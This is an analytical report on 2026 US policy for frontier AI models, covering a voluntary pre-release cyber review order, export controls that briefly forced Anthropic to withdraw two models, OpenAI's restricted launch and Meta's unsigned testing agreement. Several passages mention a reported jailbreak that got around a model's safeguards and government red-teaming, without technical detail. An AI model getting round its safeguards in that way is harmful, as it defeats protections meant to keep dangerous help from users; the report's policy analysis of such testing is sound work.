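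On May 6, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told an interviewer that new models should come out after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it in the United States, so the comparison suggested that the government would be able to block a model. Two days later, Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) described a draft order that required no government approval.

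Some coverage missed the change. Shortly before the planned signing, ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* still warned that developers "could be forced" to hand over their models.

The leaked draft that Trump was due to sign calls for a "voluntary framework" and disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the draft in full. The June order repeats the disclaimer word for word.

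The only important difference between the canceled order and the June order is the length of the review window. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) compared the two texts and found them nearly identical. Describing the June order as a retreat from mandatory to voluntary review is therefore misleading, although Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said the canceled version had "stricter requirements", and Defense One (2026) presented the language against licensing as part of the new version.

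### Why Trump called off the signing

The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start on the afternoon of Thursday, May 21, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

The most prominent opponent was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as Trump's AI and crypto czar but still advised him. According to the Washington Post's account, reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), Sacks had told officials earlier in the week that he could accept the order, though he wanted a shorter window. He then took his objections directly to the president.

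Sacks mainly argued that a voluntary system could become mandatory in practice, with companies feeling that they needed government approval before each release. The draft's disclaimer rules out a legal duty under the order, but this does not fully answer his argument, because a company may still find it hard to refuse a review that the White House wants and its competitors have accepted.

Sacks also warned that reviews would slow down small updates to existing models. According to the Post, officials replied that companies only had to share models up to 90 days in advance and that minor updates would face no delay. The draft doesn't mention updates, so whether they were delayed would have depended on how agencies wrote the framework.

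He also worried that a future administration might abuse the system. Officials answered that the order would not bind future administrations, but this doesn't seem to address his concern. A later president could drop the promise that reviews were voluntary and keep the tests and the staff, and companies would already be in the habit of submitting models.

On his podcast that month, Sacks had made a more basic objection to requiring government approval before a release, saying it was "solving a problem that didn't really exist" because Anthropic and other companies were already keeping such models from the public. Pigman (2026) notes in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* that Sacks still considered the concerns about Mythos legitimate. His objection holds only while every developer with a comparable model withholds it, including those that would profit from releasing it.

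Others in the industry had narrower complaints. Companies had pushed to cut the window from 90 days to 14, according to press reports that Pigman cites. In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), a technology industry source asked why the Treasury, which had little obvious expertise in software flaws, would have a leading role. The source also asked whether a company could still share its model during the 90 days with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

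Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but agreed that 90 days would put participating labs at a disadvantage, because they would release their models later than labs that did not take part. They also doubted that CAISI had enough staff to keep up, citing a recent three-month period in which developers released six models.

The order had supporters too. OpenAI backed it, according to Semafor, and Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign it. Some officials argued that without reviews, China could turn the new models against the United States. Days before the planned signing, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged the president to go further and make testing mandatory.

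It is unclear what part Zuckerberg played. The Post reported that he and Musk warned Trump that the vetting system could hold back AI development, and Semafor also lists them among those who persuaded the White House to stop. According to Axios, both men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which would be early enough to influence the decision. Musk denied this, saying that he spoke with Trump only after Trump had called off the signing, and that he did not know what was in the order. Meta said that Zuckerberg, too, spoke with Trump only afterwards.

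The Post's timeline gives the denials some support, because it places the two men's calls on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had announced the postponement. But The Post also reported that Trump told his staff after those calls that the order could not move forward. Zuckerberg may therefore have helped to delay the order even if he had nothing to do with the canceled ceremony. The reports rely on anonymous sources, so the sequence remains uncertain.

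Scheduling may also have contributed to the postponement. Several chief executives could not attend the ceremony, according to people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

The delay lasted less than two weeks. Trump discussed the order with Sacks and White House staff on Monday, June 1, and signed it the next day with a 30-day window. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter window and kept the framework voluntary while others were still pushing to make it mandatory. The source also credited Sacks with limiting the order to advanced models, and both him and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, with pushing for the language against licensing. The May draft already contained that limit and the licensing language, so Sacks cannot have won them as concessions after the postponement.

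### What the June order provides

The Federal Register published Executive Order 14409 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns defense against hackers. For example, the Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Section 3 covers the review of AI models.

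Section 3 directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The NSA is the military's electronic intelligence agency, and CISA protects civilian networks. The three must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The order gives no figure for the threshold and doesn't describe the tests, and the government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

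The threshold covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground, a large difference from the CAISI agreements. Meta had rated Muse Spark a high risk for chemical and biological weapons but not for hacking, so it might well have fallen below the threshold, although nobody outside the government can check.

The NSA director makes the decision and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the CISA director and other defense officials. Read strictly, this provision of the order is about where to set the threshold. The order doesn't separately name the official who applies the threshold to a particular model, but that is presumably the NSA director as well.

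The order does not mention CAISI, and it gives NIST only a consulting role in designing the process. This fits The Philadelphia Inquirer's account of a dispute in which some officials wanted to give intelligence agencies more responsibility and sideline CAISI.

**What a developer can do.** The agencies must design a voluntary framework together with AI developers. It has to let a developer do three things:

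- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will receive the model early.

The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner, and the first to get the model. The remaining partners are supposed to help make critical infrastructure more secure. The order does not name them, but elsewhere it tells CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

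Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that, under the same provision of the May draft, officials who help select the partners could favor some companies over others, and that those left out might be less prepared when attackers get similar tools. The order sets no criteria for selecting partners and does not limit how long they can have the model before the public does.

A developer would be handing over one of its most valuable secrets, so government access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, use, nondisclosure and insider risk, which is the chance that someone with authorized access will steal or misuse the model. The order leaves the details to the framework. It creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer seeking a remedy for a leak would need to rely on a separate agreement or another law.

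The agencies had 60 days to create the benchmark and the framework. In *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calculated the deadline as August 1, 2026. The White House completed the framework at the start of August but did not publish it, according to Fortune (2026).

Under the order's licensing clause, nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. An agency therefore cannot cite Section 3 as its authority for a licensing system. This is narrower than Defense One's description, which was that the order "forbids" agencies to impose such requirements. Another provision preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, so an agency with separate authority over exports, for example, could still use it against an AI company.

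### The dates for an imaginary model

The order's 30-day period ends when a model is released to trusted partners, as Roll Call (2026) correctly reports. The May draft measured its 90 days in the same way. Many summaries of the order get this wrong. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the 30 days as time to assess models "before they are released", which most readers would take to mean released to the public.

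Suppose a company is developing a model with strong hacking abilities. It plans to give the model to a group of banks and utilities on October 1, 2026, and to the public on November 12. In the summer it asks the government whether the model is covered, and the government says it is. The table shows the earliest date the government would get access under each reading.

| | June order | May draft | June order, if the 30 days ran before public release |
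|---|---|---|---|
| Government access begins | September 1 | July 3 | October 13 |
| Trusted partners receive the model | October 1 | October 1 | October 1 |
| Public release | November 12 | November 12 | November 12 |
| Government's lead over the partners | 30 days | 90 days | none |
| Government's lead over the public | 72 days | 132 days | 30 days |

Under the mistaken reading, the government would get the model 12 days after the banks and utilities. It could not examine the model before deciding with the company who else should have it, which is much of the reason for giving the government access first. In this example, the actual order gives the government up to 72 days with the model before the public release, and more if the trusted partners have it for longer.

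The company does not have to follow this timetable. Thirty days is a maximum, so it could offer ten. It could also never ask whether its model is covered and release the model to everyone on October 1. The order contains no penalty for this, and it does not require a participating company to delay its release if the government finds something alarming. Before the planned May signing, Mitchell's sources had predicted that the order would not specify what should happen if a review found a model dangerous, and the signed text does not.

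Critics disagreed about whether such a system was too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted by Lennett, said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a win for the "military-industrial complex" and dismissed its "voluntarism" as a fiction. Sanders is right about the text, which requires nothing of developers. Thierer objects to how officials might use the order, which offers little protection against informal pressure.

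The June order did not replace the CAISI agreements or require a company to sign one. In June, before the new framework existed, a developer could agree to CAISI testing and decide later whether to submit its models most capable of hacking for the separate review.

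## How the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already agreed to testing

Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the White House's request. Both companies had CAISI agreements and had briefed the government before launch, so companies that had not signed could see that an agreement might not keep the government from restricting their models.

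### How Anthropic lost and regained its models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

The government had already helped test Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

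Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the order followed a paper in which Amazon researchers described a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and the next morning. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials of the launch several times and that they had not objected until then.

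On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", without further details. Fable 5 was still online when the deadline passed. The legal order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access at about 10 p.m.

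Lutnick's letter required a license before Anthropic could provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) mentions financial and civil penalties for disobeying. Bloomberg, cited in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, reported a threat of criminal charges too. In principle, American users could keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

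The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said it was narrow and gave users nothing they could not get from other public models. Anthropic shared the research with Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. David Sacks said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

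Anthropic later reported that CAISI had tested both the original safeguards and an improved version and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the company's summary of CAISI's opinion is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had led to the order.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15, and daily talks followed. On June 26, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5. The permission also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. His letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

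In return, Anthropic made the changes and promises set out in its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It trained a new classifier to catch dangerous requests and said this blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to have its own engineers work alongside them. It also offered to provide computing power for the government's research and to warn the government promptly about significant jailbreaks. These promises go well beyond what companies agree to do under the CAISI agreements, as NIST publicly describes them.

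### How export controls can reach a model already on sale

Export controls usually stop shipments of goods such as advanced chips. They can also interrupt a service that people already use, because a license requirement applies to every new transfer, even if the product is already on sale.

The controls cover goods, software and "technology", which the regulations define roughly as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The order could therefore cover Anthropic's foreign staff in America.

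The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, can also skip the usual process of proposing a rule and inviting comments. It can immediately impose a license requirement on a company by sending it an "is informed" letter. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

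With Anthropic, the department went further and treated remote use of a model as a release of technology, so Anthropic would have needed a license to answer each request a foreign customer sent to Fable 5. Anthropic could comply by cutting off access because the model was closed. A similar letter would achieve much less against an open-weight model, so keeping Muse Spark closed had made Meta more exposed to this kind of order.

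The letter had two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation about the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The jailbreak aside, there was some other support for the second ground. Semafor reported that the government was worried about Anthropic giving Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

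But the order's scope seems to conflict with BIS's earlier position. BIS had told companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. The military intelligence rule also concerns particular countries, whereas Lutnick's letter covered all foreigners, including citizens of close allies.

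Rozenshtein found the legal theory more plausible for specific outputs. If a model gives a foreign user information needed for a cyberattack, the answer itself might count as controlled technology. But this would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards were failing to block such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. The controls lasted 18 days, less time than most lawsuits take to reach a ruling.

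### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. On June 24, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the model would go first to a small group of partners because of the request, The Information reported. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

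OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on June 26. Publicly, it wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. But in a memo to employees quoted by Quartz (2026), Altman described the government as approving access "customer by customer", which sounds like a veto over individual customers. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reported that the government had approved the participants.

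OpenAI complied, but Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer networks. It described the arrangement as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the framework required by the June order. On July 8, twelve days after the preview began, the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

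Neither voluntary arrangement explains this delay. The CAISI agreements give the government no known power to hold back a release, and the June order's framework did not yet exist. OpenAI's limited release resembled the order's plan for trusted partners, but no one had yet settled the procedure for that plan.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented its decision as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. There is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's model off the market after that competitor turned down an informal request.

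### Whether voluntary review works as licensing

A licensing law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a product and penalizes releases without it. Several critics argue that the administration has created such a system without passing a law. The Foundation for American Innovation's June 26 post, *What Should Be Done* (2026), presents the two cases as proof that the June order had always been a disguised licensing regime. That overstates the order's role, since Lutnick had used a different law against Anthropic.

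In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though he accepts that no single step does. The government had withdrawn one company's models, decided when another company could launch, and then completed a secret framework for reviewing future releases. Conner thinks the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer, so a company that volunteers for review is not really choosing freely.

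Conner (2026) wrote about the subject again in October in a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*. He points out that the framework's secrecy leaves outsiders unsure which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating company can still share its model with foreign governments. The secrecy also makes his own claim harder to prove, because the framework's text would be some of the best evidence of whether developers need approval.

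Officials' statements are stronger evidence for Conner's view than his inferences about what OpenAI was thinking. The day after the order against Anthropic, Axios reported that an administration official had said any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. In July, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order's voluntary review pathway.

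The main legal objection is that the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security published an argument that the administration would legally need a statute to create one, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so by executive order. But OpenAI acted on a request, so there was no order for a judge to strike down.

The action against Anthropic rested on a statute, and Lutnick could have taken it even if Trump had never signed the June order. It concerned two particular models and ended once the company had improved its safeguards, so in that respect it was more like a product recall. But it was also licensing in the ordinary sense. Lutnick's letter imposed a license requirement, which applied to Anthropic's best models for 18 days, and his letter of June 26 came with a list of institutions that could use Mythos 5 without a license.

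Officials described the order as a last resort. One told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause, and that Trump did not want to hurt the industry. Another source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously. Kessler told Congress that the decision came from the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He confirmed that no other agency had formally reviewed it, but said the law did not require that for such letters. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defended the action, saying company profits should not come before Americans' safety.

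If this account is right, a developer that fixes problems promptly should have little to fear. The speed of the reversal supports the account, but the treatment of OpenAI does not. The White House asked OpenAI to hold back its model without publicly accusing the company of ignoring a flaw or refusing to cooperate.

Adam Thierer, the R Street Institute critic who had called the June order's voluntarism a fiction, thought the result was worse than licensing. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, Chilson and Thierer (2026) compared the order against Anthropic to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without saying why. They had opposed an FDA-style approval process because of its red tape, but here they objected that officials had acted without explaining their concerns, so other developers could not know what might bring the same treatment. They expected companies to delay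 new models as a result. In August, Thierer told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026).

A license normally gives a company some assurance that its product can stay on the market, but Anthropic's cooperation with the government did not provide this. Anthropic had let the government test its safeguards and told officials its launch date, yet its model was off the market three days after release.

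Conner, Thierer and Anthropic all want Congress to write clear rules, but they want different ones. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. Chilson and Thierer suspect Anthropic will use the episode to win the kind of pre-release licensing they oppose. Conner would allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review.

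The evidence from June and July supports the word "licensing" for how the government treated models with hacking abilities at about the level of Mythos, but it does not show that every frontier model needed approval. The official who set Mythos as the threshold also told Axios that the administration did not see other existing models as national security threats.

### What a company without an agreement could learn

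Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still offline on June 23, when the New York Times reported the request to Meta. Signing a CAISI agreement had not protected Anthropic, and refusing to sign one would not protect another company, because the government's export control powers do not depend on an agreement.

Cooperation may still have helped. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government before launch and had to delay its broad release by twelve days, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using. When Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Anthropic, he cited "significant progress" in the talks and the company's commitment to work with the government on future releases. Anthropic could also use CAISI's tests of the new safeguards to show that it had fixed the problem.

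Anthropic was unusual, however, because it was already fighting the administration in court. The Defense Department had labeled it a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. A company on better terms with the White House might have expected gentler treatment, and one with models much less capable than Mythos had less to fear in the short term.

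A company that signed might also be supplying evidence for a future restriction if it gave CAISI a model with its safeguards removed. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis of Anthropic's models, he said that this kind of assessment was the job of CAISI, which belongs to the same department. But refusing government testing would not have protected Anthropic, since the warning that led to the order came from another company.

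## The request to Meta and the company's reply

Meta was negotiating its own CAISI agreement while Anthropic's models were offline. The New York Times made the talks public on June 23, 2026. *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, by Mickle, Tan and Frenkel, relied on four people familiar with the confidential request, who spoke anonymously because they were not authorized to discuss it.

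By their account, the Trump administration had made the request by email, and Meta's policy team had been negotiating with the Commerce Department about how to proceed. Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement, and it was unclear whether they would reach one.

The reporters did not quote the emails, name the officials who sent them or say when the first one arrived. Their description of the administration as "pressing" Meta therefore depends on how their sources saw the exchange. The word could describe either a single polite reminder or a series of increasingly impatient messages.

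### Which agreement the government wanted

The article covers both CAISI's testing and the June order, but some retellings treated them as the same thing. The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), published the next day, presents the order as the source of the reviews that Meta had not yet accepted. It adds that a framework "only weeks old" would govern how long evaluators could keep a model and what they could do with their findings.

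Meta could not have joined that framework in June because it did not exist yet. The request was almost certainly for an agreement with CAISI, since the other five companies had such agreements and Meta was talking to CAISI's parent department.

Mickle and colleagues also made the common mistake of counting the order's 30 days back from a model's public release. Quartz avoided this mistake in its summary of the story.

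One of the reporters' sources, who was involved in setting up the reviews under the June order, said it was unclear who would lead them and what standards models would have to meet. CAISI had stepped up its efforts to play a part. The order did not mention CAISI, so the office had some reason to want Meta to sign quickly. With Meta's agreement, it could have argued that it already had working arrangements with every company the new reviews were likely to affect. But nobody quoted in the article says this was the motive, and the office had been signing such agreements since 2024.

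Two government officials told the reporters that companies had been submitting models for several months as a "goodwill gesture", for intelligence and defense officials to check for national security risks. "Several months" is too short for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose first agreements date from 2024. The description of who did the checking is more useful, because NIST had not listed the agencies involved.

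### What Meta and the Commerce Department said

Meta spokesperson Francis Brennan said in a statement on the day of the report that the company shared the administration's goal of American leadership in "robust and secure frontier AI". Brennan said that Meta still had details to work through, but "we hope to sign the agreement soon."

Meta emailed the same two sentences to Reuters, which printed them in *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). The identical wording suggests a prepared statement. In it, Brennan referred to "the agreement", as if a particular document were under discussion, and acknowledged that Meta had not signed it and that some details were still open. Brennan did not say what those details were, mention the emails or complain of pressure.

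Brennan used the word "hope", but Quartz and The Next Web both paraphrased this as Meta expecting to reach an agreement, although Quartz also printed the original words. The difference is small, but saying "hope" makes it easier for Meta to decline later. The anonymous sources were less optimistic than either paraphrase.

Ben Kass, a Commerce Department spokesperson, said that CAISI regularly engaged with companies about voluntary agreements. "This story is not unusual," Kass told the Times. "It is the very work CAISI is supposed to be doing." The department did not immediately respond to Reuters.

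Kass neither confirmed nor denied that the department had emailed Meta. But the general point is correct, since making such agreements was one of CAISI's assigned duties. It also doesn't contradict the four sources, because officials can repeatedly make a request they regard as routine, and the company receiving it may feel pressured.

The request was harder to treat as routine because, less than two weeks earlier, Lutnick's department had issued an order against an Anthropic model that was already on sale. The Next Web argued that, after that order, an invitation to submit models looked less like a courtesy than like "the softer end of a spectrum that has a harder end". No source reported a threat against Meta, so this is an interpretation, but it has some support because Lutnick oversaw CAISI and had also signed the letter to Anthropic.

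By then the dispute with Anthropic was easing. Trump had told Axios over the weekend that he no longer saw the company as a security concern, and Mickle and colleagues reported that its talks with the administration had been productive. But two people with knowledge of the talks could not say whether other companies would be held to the same standard.

### How Meta's words came to look like the White House's

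The technology site TechRadar opened its headline with Brennan's sentence: "'We hope to sign the agreement soon': White House calls on Meta to submit ...". In headlines of this form, the name after the colon is normally the speaker's, so a reader who saw only the headline would conclude that the White House was hoping to sign.

The article underneath correctly attributes the quotation to "a company spokesperson" and cites Reuters as its source. It also includes the sentence about sharing "the administration's goal", which the administration would be unlikely to say about itself.

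The mistake changes the meaning of the story. Meta said it hoped to sign soon on the day a newspaper reported that it had not joined the program, and it had an obvious interest in sounding cooperative. Its statement is weaker evidence that a deal was close than the same statement from the White House, which would have meant the government was publicly vouching for the progress of the talks. Kass, the only government official to comment by name in the Times, gave no forecast.

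"White House" is also more specific than the evidence allows. The Times attributed the request to the Trump administration and named only the Commerce Department as negotiating with Meta. The emails may well have come from that department.

Another retelling, *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026), presented the voluntary request as a demand and described the negotiations as "tense", a word that does not appear in the Times article. It also said that rivals including Google, Microsoft and xAI had "quietly complied", although NIST had publicly announced those three agreements seven weeks earlier.

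Guavy's *Meta Backs US AI Leadership Push, Agrees to Model Reviews*, published under the byline "Guavy AI Editorial Team", makes the opposite error. It states that Meta had agreed to let federal agencies review its most advanced models before release, and that the decision was announced on June 23. Meta had announced no such decision. The error probably came from Brennan's statement, which is friendly enough that a careless person or program could mistake it for agreement.

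### What was confirmed and what was not

The table sorts the main claims by the evidence available when the story broke.

| Claim | Evidence in late June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta had not signed but hoped to do so soon | On the record, from Brennan |
| Some details of the agreement were still open | On the record, from Brennan |
| CAISI regularly approached companies about voluntary agreements | On the record, from Kass |
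| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed in May | On the record, from NIST |
| The administration had made the request by email and was pressing Meta | Four unnamed people |
| Meta's policy team was negotiating with the Commerce Department | Unnamed people familiar with the request |
| Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement | Unnamed people, and dependent on the meaning of "major" |
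| Which models Meta would have to submit | Unknown |
| Which terms were holding up the agreement | Unknown |
| Whether Meta faced a deadline | Unknown |
| What would happen if Meta refused | Unknown |

The named statements support the basic account that Meta and the government were discussing an agreement Meta had not signed. The more newsworthy claims, that the government was pushing and that Meta stood alone, came from four people whose names and employers readers could not check. Their account is more credible than one from a single source, and neither spokesperson disputed it, but the public had no document to compare it with.

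The Times referred to Meta's "AI models". The Next Web narrowed this to the "most capable" ones and TechRadar to the "most advanced", possibly because the June order covers only models above a threshold. The difference would matter to Meta. Muse Spark had been available for 11 weeks, so that version could no longer be evaluated before deployment. An agreement could still have covered later assessments of it, but the early access would have applied to its successors.

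Press coverage mostly attributed the request to the danger of hacking. TechRadar cited a recent warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that AI systems were better than ever at launching sophisticated cyberattacks. Some industry insiders told the Times that such fears were overblown because the same technology can defend networks as easily as attack them.

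The most worrying result in Meta's safety report on Muse Spark was a "high" rating for chemical and biological weapons, a more serious concern than hacking. CAISI also tests for these risks, so officials who wanted to check that result would have had good reason to seek a CAISI agreement even without the June order.

The known CAISI agreements are voluntary, and NIST's description of them mentions no penalty for refusing. The only deadline in the Times article, the end of July, applied to the agencies designing the June order's review process. Meta could apparently have kept negotiating indefinitely, with some damage to its reputation and its relations with the administration.

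It was also unclear whether CAISI would publish its test results. On June 30, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter in which Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd urged the White House's cyber and science directors to let the office publish where possible. The letter was about CAISI's work in general, but a limit on publication would affect any company considering an agreement. Publishing results can embarrass a developer whose model does badly, but it can also help one whose model does well. Anthropic, for example, was able to cite CAISI's opinion of its safeguards. CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 17, so any such order either didn't cover all of its findings or didn't last long.

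### Whether Meta was the last major holdout

The Next Web's headline called Meta "the last holdout". Mickle and colleagues' sources had made the narrower claim that Meta was the only *major* American developer without an agreement, and even that depends on which developers count as major.

Seven weeks earlier, two news articles had suggested that there was no holdout, because neither counted Meta among the major labs. When CAISI announced its three new agreements on May 5, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that "every major U.S. frontier AI lab" now took part, and put their number at five. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* also counted "five major labs".

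Meta released Muse Spark in April, before both articles, so a new Meta model does not explain the change between May and June. The May reports most likely took their list of major labs from the list of companies with agreements, a method that would always show every major lab participating.

There were good reasons to add Meta. The Times judged that Muse Spark had nearly matched the models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Meta's own test results from April broadly support this, except in programming. Meta was also planning capital spending well into the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Next Web, so it could afford to train much stronger models. Muse Spark would probably not have counted as a frontier model under the strict definition in CAISI's comparisons, but the government has to sign up developers before they take the lead if it wants to see dangerous abilities early.

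Amazon and Nvidia also develop AI models, but the May notice from NIST names neither. Amazon had joined the research consortium of CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, and promised $5 million in computing credits for developing safety tests. According to Amazon's announcement, NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium, so membership did not give the government access to Amazon's unreleased models.

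The group of leading companies varied at later gatherings. Fortune reported that Nvidia joined Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at a White House meeting on August 4. Six companies signed a safety pledge at the White House in September, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists Nvidia and Meta among them but neither Microsoft nor Amazon. If Nvidia also counted as major in June, Meta was not the only major company without an agreement, unless Nvidia had an unannounced one.

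Smaller developers were less involved in the testing program, though some had other dealings with the government. Reflection AI, one of the companies briefed in May on the planned order, wants to be the leading US developer of open-weight models. According to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026), the company had agreed to provide AI models to the national laboratories for an Energy Department research program. The deal makes the government a user of Reflection's models, which is different from having CAISI test them for dangerous abilities before release.

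TechRadar, summarizing the Times, called Meta "one of the few" major developers that had not agreed. The Times had said Meta was the only one, but TechRadar's description may be more accurate. Among the six companies whose general-purpose models the press was comparing most often, only Meta had no known agreement, and its signature would have closed the biggest remaining gap in CAISI's access. As far as the public record shows, Amazon, Nvidia and the startups would still have been without agreements.

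## Why Meta had not signed

Meta's only known explanation was that it was still "working through the details", as its spokesperson Francis Brennan said on June 23. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not mention government testing in his opening remarks to investors on July 29, which covered new models, AI agents, glasses and advertising, according to the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). On August 10 he published a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which discussed at length how AI developers should work with the government but mentioned neither CAISI nor the agreement.

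The anonymous sources in the New York Times did not give a reason either. Every explanation more specific than "details" is therefore a journalist's inference or one drawn from what Meta did before and after the request.

### A first closed model

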